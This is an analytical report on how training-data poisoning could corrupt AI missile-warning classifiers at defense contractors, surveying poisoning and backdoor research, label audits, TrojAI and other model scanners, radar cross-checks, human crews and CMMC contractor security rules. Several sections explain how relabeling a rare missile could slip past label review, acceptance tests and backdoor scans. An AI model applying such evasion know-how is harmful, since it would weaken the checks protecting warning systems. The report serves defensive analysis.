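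Even that success may have had little to do with the patch. In many cases, the models misclassified images without a patch just as frequently, which suggests that they had learned from the many wrong labels rather than from the patch. Detecting vehicles in varied scenes is harder than sorting tiny pictures of digits, and 1,456 images are not many to learn from. Liezenga and colleagues call for larger military datasets to settle the question.

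The paper also argues that testers would notice if a model failed on a whole class. This is convincing for tanks, one of only three classes in the paper's data, but less so for a rare missile that testers count together with 9,800 other launches.

Tampered test data could also hide the damage. *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026) describes a test on MSTAR, a public collection of radar images of military vehicles. The researchers altered the background of each image so that it revealed the type of vehicle, without changing the vehicle or the label. The model scored 99.9% on test images altered in the same way and 82% on clean ones.

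### What an intruder at a contractor would have

In these experiments, the researchers decide how much access the attacker has. An intruder at a contractor would have more access than some of them assume and less than others do.

The intruder could have an advantage in controlling labels, at least with a reviewer's or administrator's account. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) explains that earlier methods restricted to labels typically assumed control of at least 85% of them, or access to the data developers use to check a model during training. The paper's own attack did noticeable harm by changing a carefully chosen 5%. An intruder with an administrator's account might have permission to change every label, so the practical limit would be how many changes go unnoticed.

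Knowledge of the model is harder to get. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined attacks that subtly alter some images to make a model misclassify another particular image, with every label left correct. They assumed the attacker knows the training data, the model's design and how its developers train it. Across 900 attacks on pictures of airplanes, the average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the attacks worked every time and 17% worked less than 40% of the time. They also note that success drops severely when the attacker has to guess at the model.

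An intruder who relabels a rare missile needs less of this knowledge, because any model flexible enough to distinguish the missile will learn its labels. The intruder would still have to guess whether the contractor's model is that flexible. Xu and colleagues also found that examples a clean model classifies confidently are harder to poison. If the same is true of changed labels, a missile that resembles something harmless would be a better target than one with an unmistakable flight path.

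The table compares the experiments with an intruder who can edit a contractor's labels and has stolen a copy of the data:

| Study | What the attacker changed | Amount | Knowledge or access assumed | Relevance to a launch model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Added documents | 250 documents | Ability to insert any text | The number does not carry over; unrelated clean data may still fail to dilute poison |
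| Gupta and colleagues | Labels in one subgroup | Half or more of the subgroup | Which examples belong to it | Closest to the rare missile; very small groups may resist |
| Dahme | Labels in one rare class | 48 labels | Write access to labels | Similar access, but doubtful numbers |
| Khan and Abusaqer | Random labels, or images and labels | 5 to 20% of images | Write access; no knowledge of the model | Random changes would probably do little here too |
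| Dey and Islam | Labels only | 3% of labels | Training images and the means to train models | Possible after a theft, if a missile could display the signal |
| Liezenga and colleagues | Images and labels | 20 to 40% of images | Write access to both | More relevant to drone and satellite imagery |
| Xu and colleagues | Images only | 1% of images | Full knowledge of data, model and training | Mostly a different attack; label access makes the task easier |

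The high success rates for backdoors apply least to satellite missile detection, because the trigger in a missile's signal would have to remain recognizable despite distance, weather and the satellite's own processing. A patch painted on a vehicle is more practical, so Liezenga and colleagues tested patches, but the success rates were among the lowest. Relabeling a whole missile type requires no added trigger, because the model learns to misclassify the missile from its normal appearance.

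Researchers can also measure an attack's result and try again. Liezenga and colleagues found no clear relation between a patch's size and its success, and concluded that an attacker would need trial and error to find settings that work. An intruder could practice on a stolen dataset, but the contractor might use a different model, or add or remove data before training. Published success rates are therefore probably higher than an intruder could expect at a contractor.

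## The checks between an altered dataset and a wrong warning

Before an altered dataset can cause a wrong warning, reviewers may catch the wrong labels, testers may reject the model, or a scan may reveal a backdoor. If the model enters service anyway, crews compare its output with data from other sensors before anyone treats a warning as an attack. This comparison is much better at stopping a false alarm than at finding a launch the software has missed.

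### Reviewing the labels

Labels are often wrong even when nobody has tampered with them. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong in the test sets of 10 popular datasets. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) reports that 8.09% of 30,908 rechecked images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, were mislabeled. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) puts the rate at 36 to 44% in ImageNet-Hard, a set of pictures that image models tend to get wrong. No comparable figure for missile-warning data is public.

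These honest mistakes make an intruder's changes harder to spot. At an error rate of 3.3%, a dataset of 100,000 detections contains 3,300 honest mistakes, compared with the 101 changed labels that might hide a rare missile. Suppose a reviewer rechecks 1,500 detections at random, roughly the number needed in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* to measure ImageNet's error rate to within two percentage points. The reviewer would find about 50 honest mistakes and one or two altered labels, with no obvious reason to treat them differently.

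The altered labels follow a pattern, since they all affect the same missile in the same direction. But a reviewer could recheck every track labeled "launch" without finding any of the altered ones, because they no longer have that label and are mixed in with 90,000 other detections. The reviewer would do better to start with an independent list of known launches, perhaps from radar records, and look each one up in the dataset.

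Even a clear pattern of errors can have an innocent explanation. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) audited a collection of 400,000 documents and found frequent, systematic errors because nobody had defined the boundaries between categories. Missile labelers with vague instructions might similarly mislabel, for example, rockets that burn out early.

Software can also look for wrong labels. In a method called confident learning, developers train a model on the data and flag the labels that conflict with its confident predictions. This works well against scattered errors. It should also catch the attack described earlier in which an intruder relabels 21 of 200 similar fires as launches, because the model would give such fires only about a 10% chance of being launches.

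The method fails when most of the labels for a group are wrong. If an intruder relabels 181 of the 200 rare launches, the model learns that this missile is harmless, and the software flags the 19 correct labels as mistakes. If the contractor let the software change those labels, all 200 would be wrong. The RVL-CDIP audit had the same problem with accidental errors. The model had learned them and predicted the wrong labels with high confidence, so only human review could establish the error rate.

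General-purpose AI models do not yet solve this. *Hard or Mislabeled?* used two AI judges and counted a label as wrong only if both rejected it. In a set of images where 32% of the labels were wrong, the judges rejected 17% of the labels. They caught only 40% of the wrong ones, and about a quarter of their rejections were mistaken.

### Tests before acceptance

A model that has learned wrong labels can still pass a test if the test labels come from the same altered pool. Suppose testers set aside 10,000 of the 100,000 detections at random. About 1,000 are launches, including 20 of the rare missile. The model misses all 20 and gets everything else right. Its score depends on whose labels the testers use:

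| Measure | Altered pool, about half the rare launches relabeled | Altered pool, all rare launches relabeled | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 99.9% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Launches detected | 980 of 990 | 980 of 980 | 980 of 1,000 |
| Rare launches detected | 0 of 10 | None listed | 0 of 20 |

Overall accuracy hardly changes because the rare missile makes up only 0.2% of the test. Even with correct labels, the model detects 98% of launches, which might satisfy a tester who checked nothing else. The failure becomes obvious only when testers count each missile type separately. If the intruder relabeled every rare launch, testers would have none to count, though a tester who expected that missile in the data might notice it was missing.

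The government can avoid this by keeping its own test set, labeled by people who did not rely on the contractor's files. Even a small set can catch the worst failures, because a model that misses a missile every time will fail on the first few correctly labeled examples. Partial failures are harder to rule out. If a model detects all 20 test examples of a missile, its miss rate for that missile in service could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level.

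The government also has to keep the test set secret. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call hidden test data crucial to TrojAI, a US intelligence research program on backdoors. Contestants' detection software often fit the examples provided to contestants too closely and did worse on others. A contractor's model could have the same weakness, whether or not an intruder had altered its training data.

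A separate test set is less useful if the government buys its labels from the same supplier or copies them from a shared collection. Like any ordinary test, it is also unlikely to reveal a backdoor.

The Defense Department's published advice on testing AI includes the *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which is for government test teams. Slides from CDAO (2024), the Department's AI office, divide the work into testing the model alone, testing it inside a larger system, testing how well it helps people make decisions, and running realistic missions against realistic adversaries. Any of these tests could reveal a hidden failure on one missile, but only if the testers include that missile. The Department's testing office says on its page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI components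 and that the methods are still emerging.

The request for missile-threat software mentioned earlier, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, came from the Department's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military. The request requires documentation of the training and test data so that the government can evaluate them, and it favors vendors that can check their models against representative cases and benchmark data. It does not make clear whether the government would label a test set of its own.

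### Scanning the finished model

Model scans are meant for buyers who cannot inspect the training data. Starting in 2020, IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, ran TrojAI to find backdoors in models that someone else had trained. The program settled on two main methods, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's numbers without running the model. Trigger inversion works backward from the model's behavior to reconstruct the signal that sets off the backdoor. Reese and colleagues found trigger inversion more powerful, especially on larger models, but it takes much more computing.

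The best TrojAI detectors did very well on the backdoors they had been built to find. In a 2024 round on large language models, the top detectors from four teams rated every poisoned model as more suspicious than every clean one. Evaluators then tried them on models whose backdoors worked less reliably, and their performance dropped, in the worst case to about the level of random guessing. That test used only 12 models. In an earlier round on question-answering models, weaker backdoors lowered the median score only slightly, by less than 0.05 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

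False alarms were a persistent problem in scans for backdoors because clean models often learn shortcuts that resemble them, such as associating cows with grass. A missile-warning model might learn to associate launches with known launch sites, and a scan could not easily show whether an intruder planted that association or the model learned it from unaltered data. Reese and colleagues also conclude that nobody can yet remove a backdoor and be certain that the model is clean.

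Newer scanners also do well in some tests and miss backdoors in others. Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner tries to make a language model repeat its poisoned training examples. It found 36 of 41 poisoned models with no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). But when *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind it on a different backdoor, only 1 of 512 outputs was related to the planted behavior.

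*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a weight test that flagged every backdoor the researchers tried. The test also flagged two of six clean models, apparently because they had been trained more slowly than the models used to set the threshold. A correction removed those false alarms, but for one family of models the threshold was based on a single clean example.

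*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) ran a publicly released scanner on 18 language models that researchers had poisoned to behave badly on a whole task, without a trigger. The scanner extracted fragments of the biased content from all 18 but flagged none of the models, because it was designed to find a trigger and there was none. This is the most relevant result for a relabeled missile, because a model that misses the missile has no added trigger either.

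A small track sorter may be easier to scan than a language model, since weight analysis works best on small models when similar ones are available for comparison. But Reese and colleagues found that methods developed for one kind of AI often fail on another. TrojAI's contests covered images, text, cybersecurity and simulated control tasks, but not infrared tracks, and the program mostly didn't cover screening the training data itself. For a small model, it may be simpler to simulate thousands of flights for each known missile and see which ones the model rejects.

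In *Data Poisoning Primer* (2026), a study for an Israeli security institute, Shay Hershkovitz is similarly skeptical of relying on any one of these methods. Hershkovitz argues that audits of finished models are expensive and can miss small distortions in important places.

### Confirmation by a second kind of sensor

The United States tries to confirm a missile attack with two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, a practice called dual phenomenology. After infrared satellites detect a possible launch, ground radars search for the missile by bouncing radio waves off it. A forest fire that triggers a false satellite alert does not produce a radar track heading for North America.

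The most detailed public description comes from a 2011 US Strategic Command instruction, which Hayes (2026) summarizes in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*. The instruction may have been superseded, but Hayes considers its main design still relevant. The instruction measures warning coverage by whether both infrared and radar sensors can detect a launch from a given area. It also acknowledges that crews can never eliminate mistaken reports.

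Requiring two sensors to agree reduces false alarms but increases missed launches. Suppose each sensor wrongly reports 1% of harmless events and misses 1% of launches, and their errors are unrelated. If commanders believed only what both sensors reported, false alarms would fall to 0.01%, but missed launches would rise to almost 2%. The real process is less strict, since one sensor's report can prompt crews to look for confirmation from the other. Even so, radar would probably not confirm the false launches reported by a model that mistakes fires for launches.

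If a model instead caused the infrared crews to miss a launch, radar might still detect the missile later. The tampering would then shorten the warning time but not hide the attack entirely. Crews would probably still have several minutes of warning for a long-range missile aimed at North America, but the delay could use up most of the warning time for a short-range missile aimed at a base overseas.

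For such regional attacks, the 2011 instruction already puts speed ahead of certainty and accepts more false reports, because short-range missiles arrive so quickly. Like a low alarm threshold, that policy makes it easier for tampering to cause a false alarm than to hide a launch. The regional and national warning systems also share satellites and some ground equipment, so a problem in one could affect the other.

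A second sensor is not always available. The Mitchell Institute (2022), an airpower think tank, warned that American ground radars struggle to track the low-flying hypersonic missiles that China and Russia are fielding. Radars can also be lost in a war. The Deccan Herald reported that Iran had destroyed billion-dollar American radar systems in the Middle East.

A second infrared satellite is not an independent check if the same altered model sorts the data from both satellites, because the model can make the same mistake with each. The instruction calls for two satellites to view the same area from different angles, which helps crews locate and identify a missile.

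### Human crews and nuclear policy

People interpret the warnings at several points. Crews at the satellite ground station decide whether to release a report, and the Missile Warning Center checks regional reports and tells users which information is false. The commander of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defense command, assesses any attack on North America. In peacetime, regional crews must take two actions to send a report, such as pressing a button twice. This prevents accidental releases but does not improve an operator's judgment, and a site commander can drop the requirement in a crisis.

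Crews have information that a track-sorting model lacks. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, notes that AI may be good at detecting a launch but unable to judge whether it is a threat, which depends on the political and military situation. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly decided that a computerized warning of American missiles was false and did not report it as an attack.

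A crew can question an alarm more easily than the absence of one. The Space Force reported 6,500 potential missile events a month in 2023. At that rate, operators would have about nine tracks an hour to judge. Software that removed 80% of the false ones would leave fewer than two, which should give crews more time for each. But if it rejected a real missile, that track would be one of more than 5,000 rejected that month. Northrop Grumman plans to have an operator make the final decision on every track, but this would help only if operators actually reconsidered the rejections. Many people would stop looking closely after months without a software error.

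Human review recently caught an AI-related intelligence error, but late. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that, during the war with Iran in spring 2026, an AI-generated report falsely stated that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. The military began planning a response. Mehta (2026) reported in *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error* that officials discovered the error shortly before the operation. There is no public evidence that anyone had tampered with the AI's data, but several people had evidently accepted its output before the error was discovered.

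American policy is clearer on nuclear launches than on the warnings that come before them. Keating (2026) recounts in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that the United States and China agreed in a 2024 joint statement that AI should not have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had gone further, promising to keep a human involved in all actions critical to informing or carrying out the president's decision. Neither commitment prevents a person from making that decision based on a bad warning.

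Arms control specialists now want more specific rules. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that governments must turn the principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. Agahi wants safeguards to ensure that AI supports human judgment rather than replaces it. Military leaders see a growing role for AI in missile defense, including command and control for the planned Golden Dome shield, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* (2026).

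### How one error could weaken several checks

The argument for confidence is that corrupting one model does not corrupt the rest of the warning system. Radar does not depend on infrared labels, and software that calculates a missile's path from the laws of motion does not learn from labels at all. Commanders also have intelligence reports and know whether a crisis is under way. This argument is strong for a false alarm about a large nuclear attack, because only the tampered model would indicate missiles.

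The checks offer less protection the more data they share. Developers often label one sensor's recordings by matching them with another's. If they used altered infrared labels to decide which radar tracks were missiles, the infrared and radar models could both learn to ignore the same missile. The same error might appear in the contractor's test set, perhaps the government's, and the recordings that crews use in training. Hershkovitz makes a similar point about public sources such as Wikipedia, which could mislead AI models and human analysts in the same way because both use them.

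Combining the sensors in one tool creates another shared weakness. The software in the DIU request would do this and show or return results within five seconds. It could detect connections that separate crews would miss. But if one model interprets both the infrared and the radar data, their agreement may not give a commander independent confirmation. The military could preserve the independent check by keeping a separate radar display that does not use the model.

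The request also requires the tool to show its reasoning, the origin of its data and its confidence in each result. Knowing the origin of the data would help a crew recognize when two apparent confirmations came from the same source. The confidence score is less dependable, because it comes from the model that may have learned the wrong labels. If an intruder had relabeled just over half of the rare launches, the model would be nearly undecided about that missile, and a careful operator might look again. If the intruder had relabeled all of them, the model would reject the missile with high confidence.

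## What CMMC and related contractor rules require

Several layers of federal rules require defense contractors to protect government information on their own networks. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is the Defense Department's program for checking that they comply. The Department planned to make outside assessments mandatory for many contractors in November 2026 but suspended that step in July, so most companies now assess themselves. CMMC does not cover the classified systems that hold real missile-warning data.

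### The basic clause in federal contracts

The most basic rules are in FAR 52.204-21, a clause that agencies across the government put in their contracts. (The Federal Acquisition Regulation, or FAR, is the government's purchasing rulebook.) The clause protects federal contract information (FCI), which is information that the government does not intend to make public and that it provides to a company, or the company generates for it, under a contract. FCI does not include simple payment details.

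Companies of any size that hold federal contract information (FCI) have had to meet 15 security requirements since 2016, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). The requirements include limiting systems to authorized users, checking those users' identities, scanning for malicious software, fixing known flaws promptly and escorting visitors. Contracts solely for off-the-shelf commercial products are exempt.

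Labels that a company makes for the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) are normally at least federal contract information (FCI), because the company generates them under a government contract. They may also be controlled unclassified information (CUI). Contractors often depend on the agency's markings to know which rules apply.

### The defense clause and its deadlines

DFARS 252.204-7012, a clause from the Defense Department's supplement to the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), applies to contractors' unclassified systems that hold defense-related controlled unclassified information (CUI). Since the end of 2017, companies with this clause in their contracts have had to meet the security requirements in NIST SP 800-171. If they store CUI with an outside cloud service, the service has to meet a separate federal security baseline.

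A contractor must report a cyber incident to the Department within 72 hours of discovering it. Echelon Cyber, a security company, notes that the July suspension did not change this deadline. The contractor must also keep complete copies of the affected systems for at least 90 days so that the Department can decide whether to examine them. It must hand over any malicious software it isolates. A subcontractor reports to the Department directly and gives the incident number to the company that hired it. These duties cover unauthorized changes to data as well as theft.

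The 72-hour reporting deadline runs from discovery, so it helps only with companies that find an intrusion and keep quiet about it. It would have made a difference to the contractor in the Senate's 2014 inquiry that waited months to report intrusions it already knew about. At the unnamed defense company that CISA described, the 72 hours would not have started for most of the time the intruders were inside.

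### NIST SP 800-171 and SP 800-172

NIST SP 800-171 is the federal standard for protecting CUI on contractors' systems. The Department uses Revision 2, which has 110 requirements in 14 groups, including access control, staff training and physical security.

Several of the requirements address weaknesses that intruders exploited in the thefts described earlier. A company must use multifactor authentication, such as a password plus a code from a phone, for administrators and for anyone who logs in over a network. It must give users only the access their jobs need, log what they do, and protect its systems when employees leave. The unnamed defense company evidently fell short on the last of these, since intruders used a former employee's account.

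Many requirements leave the details to the company. For example, a company must scan for known flaws "periodically" but decides how often. This flexibility suits a standard that covers both university laboratories and shipyards, but it also means assessors can disagree. The Cyber AB, the private body that oversees CMMC's outside assessors, lists inconsistent interpretations among the problems it wants reform to fix.

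NIST published Revision 3 in May 2024, but the Department has not adopted it for CMMC. Officials who run the assessor program told GAO that updating the training and examinations could take up to a year after a rule change.

NIST SP 800-172 adds 35 tougher requirements for CUI connected with critical programs, written with advanced persistent threats in mind. The Department selected 24 of them for CMMC, including a security operations center that works around the clock, a response team that can deploy within 24 hours, yearly penetration tests (attempted break-ins by specialists), and regular hunts like the one that exposed the intruders at the unnamed defense company.

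### The three CMMC levels

In late 2019 Congress ordered the Department of Defense to develop a consistent cybersecurity framework for its contractors. The Department launched CMMC in 2020, simplified it after complaints about its cost and complexity, and issued the current program rule in October 2024. *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (Federal Register, 2024) requires contractors to have a given CMMC level to win certain contracts.

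CMMC mostly checks whether contractors meet obligations they already have. The law firm McDermott notes in *CMMC Level 2* that Levels 1 and 2 add no security requirements to those in the FAR clause and SP 800-171. A company that had met its existing obligations would only need to prove it. At Level 3, however, CMMC itself makes the 24 tougher requirements binding.

The office that needs the product or service chooses the level, based on how sensitive the information is. The table shows the original plan and what remains of it:

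| Level | Information | Requirements | Who assesses, under the original plan | Gaps | Since July 13, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | FCI | 15 | The company, every year | None allowed | In force |
| 2 | CUI | 110 | Every three years: an outside organization for defense-related CUI, the company itself for other CUI | Some, for up to 180 days | Self-assessment only |
| 3 | CUI for critical programs | 134 | An outside organization for the 110, then the Department for the other 24, every three years | Some, for up to 180 days | Suspended |

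At every level, the company must also affirm each year that it still complies. It enters its results in a Defense Department database that contracting officers check before awarding a contract.

The outside assessors work for private companies that the Cyber AB authorizes. Each company must first pass a Level 2 assessment by the Department's own assessors. Outside assessors read the contractor's policies and technical records, interview employees and test selected security measures, according to CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*. A self-assessment is supposed to cover the same requirements, but the contractor decides whether its own evidence is good enough.

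### How the 110-point score works

A company at Level 2 starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it has not met, depending on how much harm the gap could do. Enough requirements are worth five points that the score can fall as low as −203.

A company that meets every requirement gets final status, which lasts three years. A company with gaps can get conditional status if it scores at least 88 out of 110 (80%) and the remaining gaps are minor. Ancitus, an unofficial guide to the regulation, explains that a company can generally defer only one-point requirements. As an exception, a company that encrypts its CUI with software the government has not validated loses three points but can still defer the fix. A company cannot defer a few of the one-point requirements, such as escorting visitors. A company with conditional status has 180 days to close its gaps before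 that status expires.

Suppose a company that labels images meets all but five of the requirements:

| Gap | Points lost | Can the company defer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Employees can reuse old passwords | 1 | Yes |
| Repeated failed logins do not lock an account | 1 | Yes |
| Unattended screens stay unlocked | 1 | Yes |
| Encryption software lacks government validation | 3 | Yes |
| Only administrators and remote users need multifactor authentication | 3 | No |

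The company loses nine points and scores 101, well above 88, but it does not qualify for conditional status because it cannot defer the gap in multifactor authentication. If it extends multifactor authentication to the rest of its staff, its score rises to 104 and it qualifies, with 180 days to fix the other four gaps. Another company with 23 minor gaps, worth one point each, would score 87 and fail.

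### Classified systems

CUI is unclassified by definition, and the DFARS clause applies only to unclassified systems. The National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM), which has been a federal regulation (32 CFR part 117) since 2021, governs contractors' classified systems. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency oversees most defense contractors' compliance with it.

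A company needs a government clearance before it can hold classified information, and so do the employees who handle that information. The company cannot put classified data on a computer system until the agency authorizes the system. The agency judges the system against controls from NIST SP 800-53, a much longer catalog that federal agencies use for their own systems. The company must report a cyber incident on a classified system immediately. Secure rooms for intelligence data, like the one at Enabled Intelligence, must also meet the intelligence agencies' rules.

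The CMMC suspension did not affect contractor systems that store real launch tracks, because the government already approves those systems itself. CMMC applies to the surrounding unclassified work if it involves FCI or CUI. That could include synthetic data for early development, labels on commercial satellite images, and the office network where a company writes its labeling software. If a contractor's staff label images on NGA's computers, NGA's security rules apply.

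One company can easily fall under both sets of rules. It might have a classified network that the government has inspected and, in the same building, an office network that nobody outside the company has ever assessed. The intruders described earlier mostly got into office networks of this kind.

### The suspension of outside assessments

The Department planned to introduce CMMC in four phases over three years:

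| Phase | Planned start | Main change | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | November 10, 2025 | Self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2 | In force |
| 2 | November 10, 2026 | Outside assessments at Level 2 | Suspended |
| 3 | November 2027 | Government assessments at Level 3 | Suspended |
| 4 | November 2028 | CMMC in all covered contracts | Suspended |

On July 13, 2026, the Department of War suspended Phase 2 of CMMC and every later milestone, effective immediately (*Forging the Arsenal of Freedom*, 2026). Fuentes, Nagel and colleagues (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight, describe two memoranda issued that day, one creating a CMMC Reform Task Force and the other instructing contracting officers. Guides written before July, including GAO's March 2026 report, still give the old schedule.

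Some program offices had begun asking for outside assessments before the deadline. Contracting officers must now remove those requirements, along with any for Level 3, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026). They must amend open solicitations as soon as practicable, and existing contracts by the next scheduled administrative change or the next time the government exercises an option to extend.

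The instruction has no exception for companies that also do classified work. The Department had previously been stricter with these companies. In January 2025, it allowed senior officials to waive CMMC assessments for particular purchases, but said in its guidance that a waiver was inappropriate if the work required cleared contractors.

The underlying duties remain, and most of them never depended on CMMC, as the law firm Wiley stresses in *DOD Pauses CMMC 2.0 Implementation*. The Department of War's *About CMMC* confirms that contractors must still meet Revision 2 of SP 800-171 and complete the Phase 1 self-assessments. The Department can also inspect contractors itself, and its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, told reporters that it could do so at any time, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running*. But it has promised only "select"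 inspections and has not announced how many.

### Cost and the shortage of assessors

The Department's main reason for the suspension was the burden on small companies, which make up roughly three quarters of the defense industrial base. In her memorandum, Davies called the program "structurally incompatible" with the need to expand that base quickly (quoted in Ramish and Prince, 2026, *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks*). Callye Keen, who runs a small manufacturer in Virginia, said his company has to choose every year between meeting such requirements and buying a machine or hiring an engineer.

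CSIS reports the Department's estimate that a small company's first outside Level 2 assessment would cost about $102,000. About $31,000 of that would go to the assessors, and the rest would cover the company's preparation and participation. The Small Business Administration's estimate of the total cost of compliance is much higher, at up to about $594,000, because it includes new equipment, software and staff.

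If these figures describe similar companies, the outside assessment accounts for about a sixth of the total and the assessors' fee for about a twentieth. Most of the remainder pays for security measures that contractors with CUI have been required to have since 2017, and the suspension does not excuse them from any of these measures. The suspension therefore saves a small company a lot of money only if the company had been ignoring the standard and now expects to continue.

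Some companies have reason to object to the cost of compliance. Prime contractors have demanded CMMC Level 2 from suppliers that handle no controlled unclassified information (CUI), in case the primes need to share some later. Such a supplier would be paying for protection it doesn't need. Newcomers also have to pay before they win their first contract, while established contractors may already have a compliant network. Companies with fixed-price contracts can recover the expense only by charging more in future bids.

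CMMC has a shortage of assessors. In December 2025 there were 92 authorized assessment organizations and 633 certified assessors. The Department had estimated in its rulemaking that more than 76,000 companies would need an outside Level 2 assessment. Even if those assessments were spread evenly over three years, each organization would have to do more than five a week, and a proper assessment takes a team days or weeks. Host (2026), in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*, reported that experts thought the program needed thousands of outside assessors instead of around 100.

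Four months before the suspension, GAO warned that the Department had no documented plan for a shortage of assessors and was counting on waivers, which could undermine the program if officials used too many. More assessors would probably have entered the market as the deadline approached, but the suspension has given them less reason to. If the Department restarts the program, it may face the same shortage.

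Davies also argues that the program measures the wrong thing. "Compliance doesn't equal security," she told a conference in September, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*. She wants continuous checks that keep pace with attackers instead of an assessment that shows a company's condition on one day. She complained, too, that CMMC does nothing to make production-line machinery more resilient.

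She is right that a company can pass in January and leave a serious flaw open in March, but a self-assessment every three years has the same weakness and provides less evidence. Her argument is a much better reason to add continuous monitoring than to remove the outside assessor. It may eventually lead to something stronger than CMMC, but for now companies face fewer checks than the Department had planned.

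### The record of self-assessments

The Department created CMMC because it had learned that it could not rely on contractors' assurances. In 2019 its inspector general found that companies were not consistently meeting the requirements for protecting CUI. That audit covered nine contractors' systems, according to PubKGroup's *Findings of DoD Audit and Recommendations for Cyber Enforcement*. In 2022 the inspector general reviewed 10 research contractors, and CSIS reports that all 10 were violating the NIST standard. Nineteen contractors are too few to estimate a failure rate for an industry of about 200,000 companies, but these results make it unlikely that failures are rare.

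Under the False Claims Act, the government can recover up to three times its losses, plus penalties, from a company that knowingly makes false claims for payment. Employees who report the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. A contractor that bills the government while misstating its cybersecurity could face such a case even if no one breaches its systems.

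MORSE Corp, a Massachusetts contractor that worked for the Army and Air Force, reported a score of 104 out of 110 in January 2021. A consultant told the company in July 2022 that the true score was −142, but it did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. For more than two years, an official choosing a company to handle sensitive data would have seen a nearly perfect score. MORSE paid $4.6 million in 2025.

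Hive Systems' *Update on the CMMC Pause* mentions both that settlement and an $875,000 settlement with the Georgia Tech Research Corporation. The Justice Department alleged that one of the university's laboratories had done sensitive defense research without antivirus software, and that the corporation had reported a score of 98 for a campus-wide system that did not exist.

Large contractors have settled cybersecurity cases too. In 2022, the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million to settle a former employee's lawsuit over its cybersecurity. In 2025, Raytheon, its parent company RTX and the firm that bought the business involved agreed to pay $8.4 million to settle government allegations that an internal development system lacked required protections. Raytheon had used the system for unclassified work on 29 defense contracts and subcontracts.

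No court ruled on the allegations in these settlements. The settlements are also a biased sample, because the government hears mostly about companies where an employee spoke up, so they can't show how many other scores are wrong. But they do show that a false score can stay in the Department's records for years. An outside assessment would probably have prevented that in a case as extreme as MORSE's.

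The False Claims Act may now matter more. Ramish and Prince expect contractors' statements about their own security to face greater scrutiny while no outside assessor verifies them. The threat of triple damages should make executives more careful about what they sign. But enforcement is slow and usually begins only after an insider complains, so it is little help to a program office that needs to know this month whether a supplier's network is safe.

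### The reform task force

The task force first met on July 16, 2026, with members from several parts of the Department, the Small Business Administration and the White House. It had 60 days for its review, and Davies expected to give it about 15 more to write up its recommendations. She promised to make the report public.

The Department asked contractors and assessors for comments by August 14 and received more than 1,100 responses totaling over 10,000 pages. Davies said that more than half favored the suspension and some level of reform. That probably overstates wider support, because people who answer a request about "reducing compliance burden" are likely to feel burdened.

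Industry and university groups were among those asking for relief. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement supported the suspension in *Reforming CMMC and Reducing Compliance Burden for the DIB* (2026), citing costs and the lack of assessors. According to Cummings's *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review* (2026), universities wanted more flexible requirements and better access to the Department's experts.

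In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026), Katie Arrington, a former chief information officer of the Department, argued against loosening the standard. The Cyber AB also defended the program but accepted that it should cut duplicate paperwork and unnecessary cost. The Cyber AB and the assessors have a financial interest in outside assessments, just as the contractors have one in avoiding them.

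By late October, the responses had begun to complicate the Department's explanation for the suspension. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause* summarizes Federal News Network's reporting on internal summaries of 997 responses, 509 of them from the defense industrial base. Some respondents complained about the price of outside assessments. Many cited software licenses, specialized systems, documentation and uncertainty about which information they had to protect. Most of those problems would remain if companies only had to assess themselves.

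The complaint about uncertainty has wide support. The chief information officer's staff acknowledged in a public post that the Department marks CUI inconsistently, and that industry and defense leaders regard this as a main operational problem. Careless marking can force a small company to secure systems that hold nothing sensitive. It can also let a company keep sensitive sensor data or labels on a network that meets only the 15 basic requirements.

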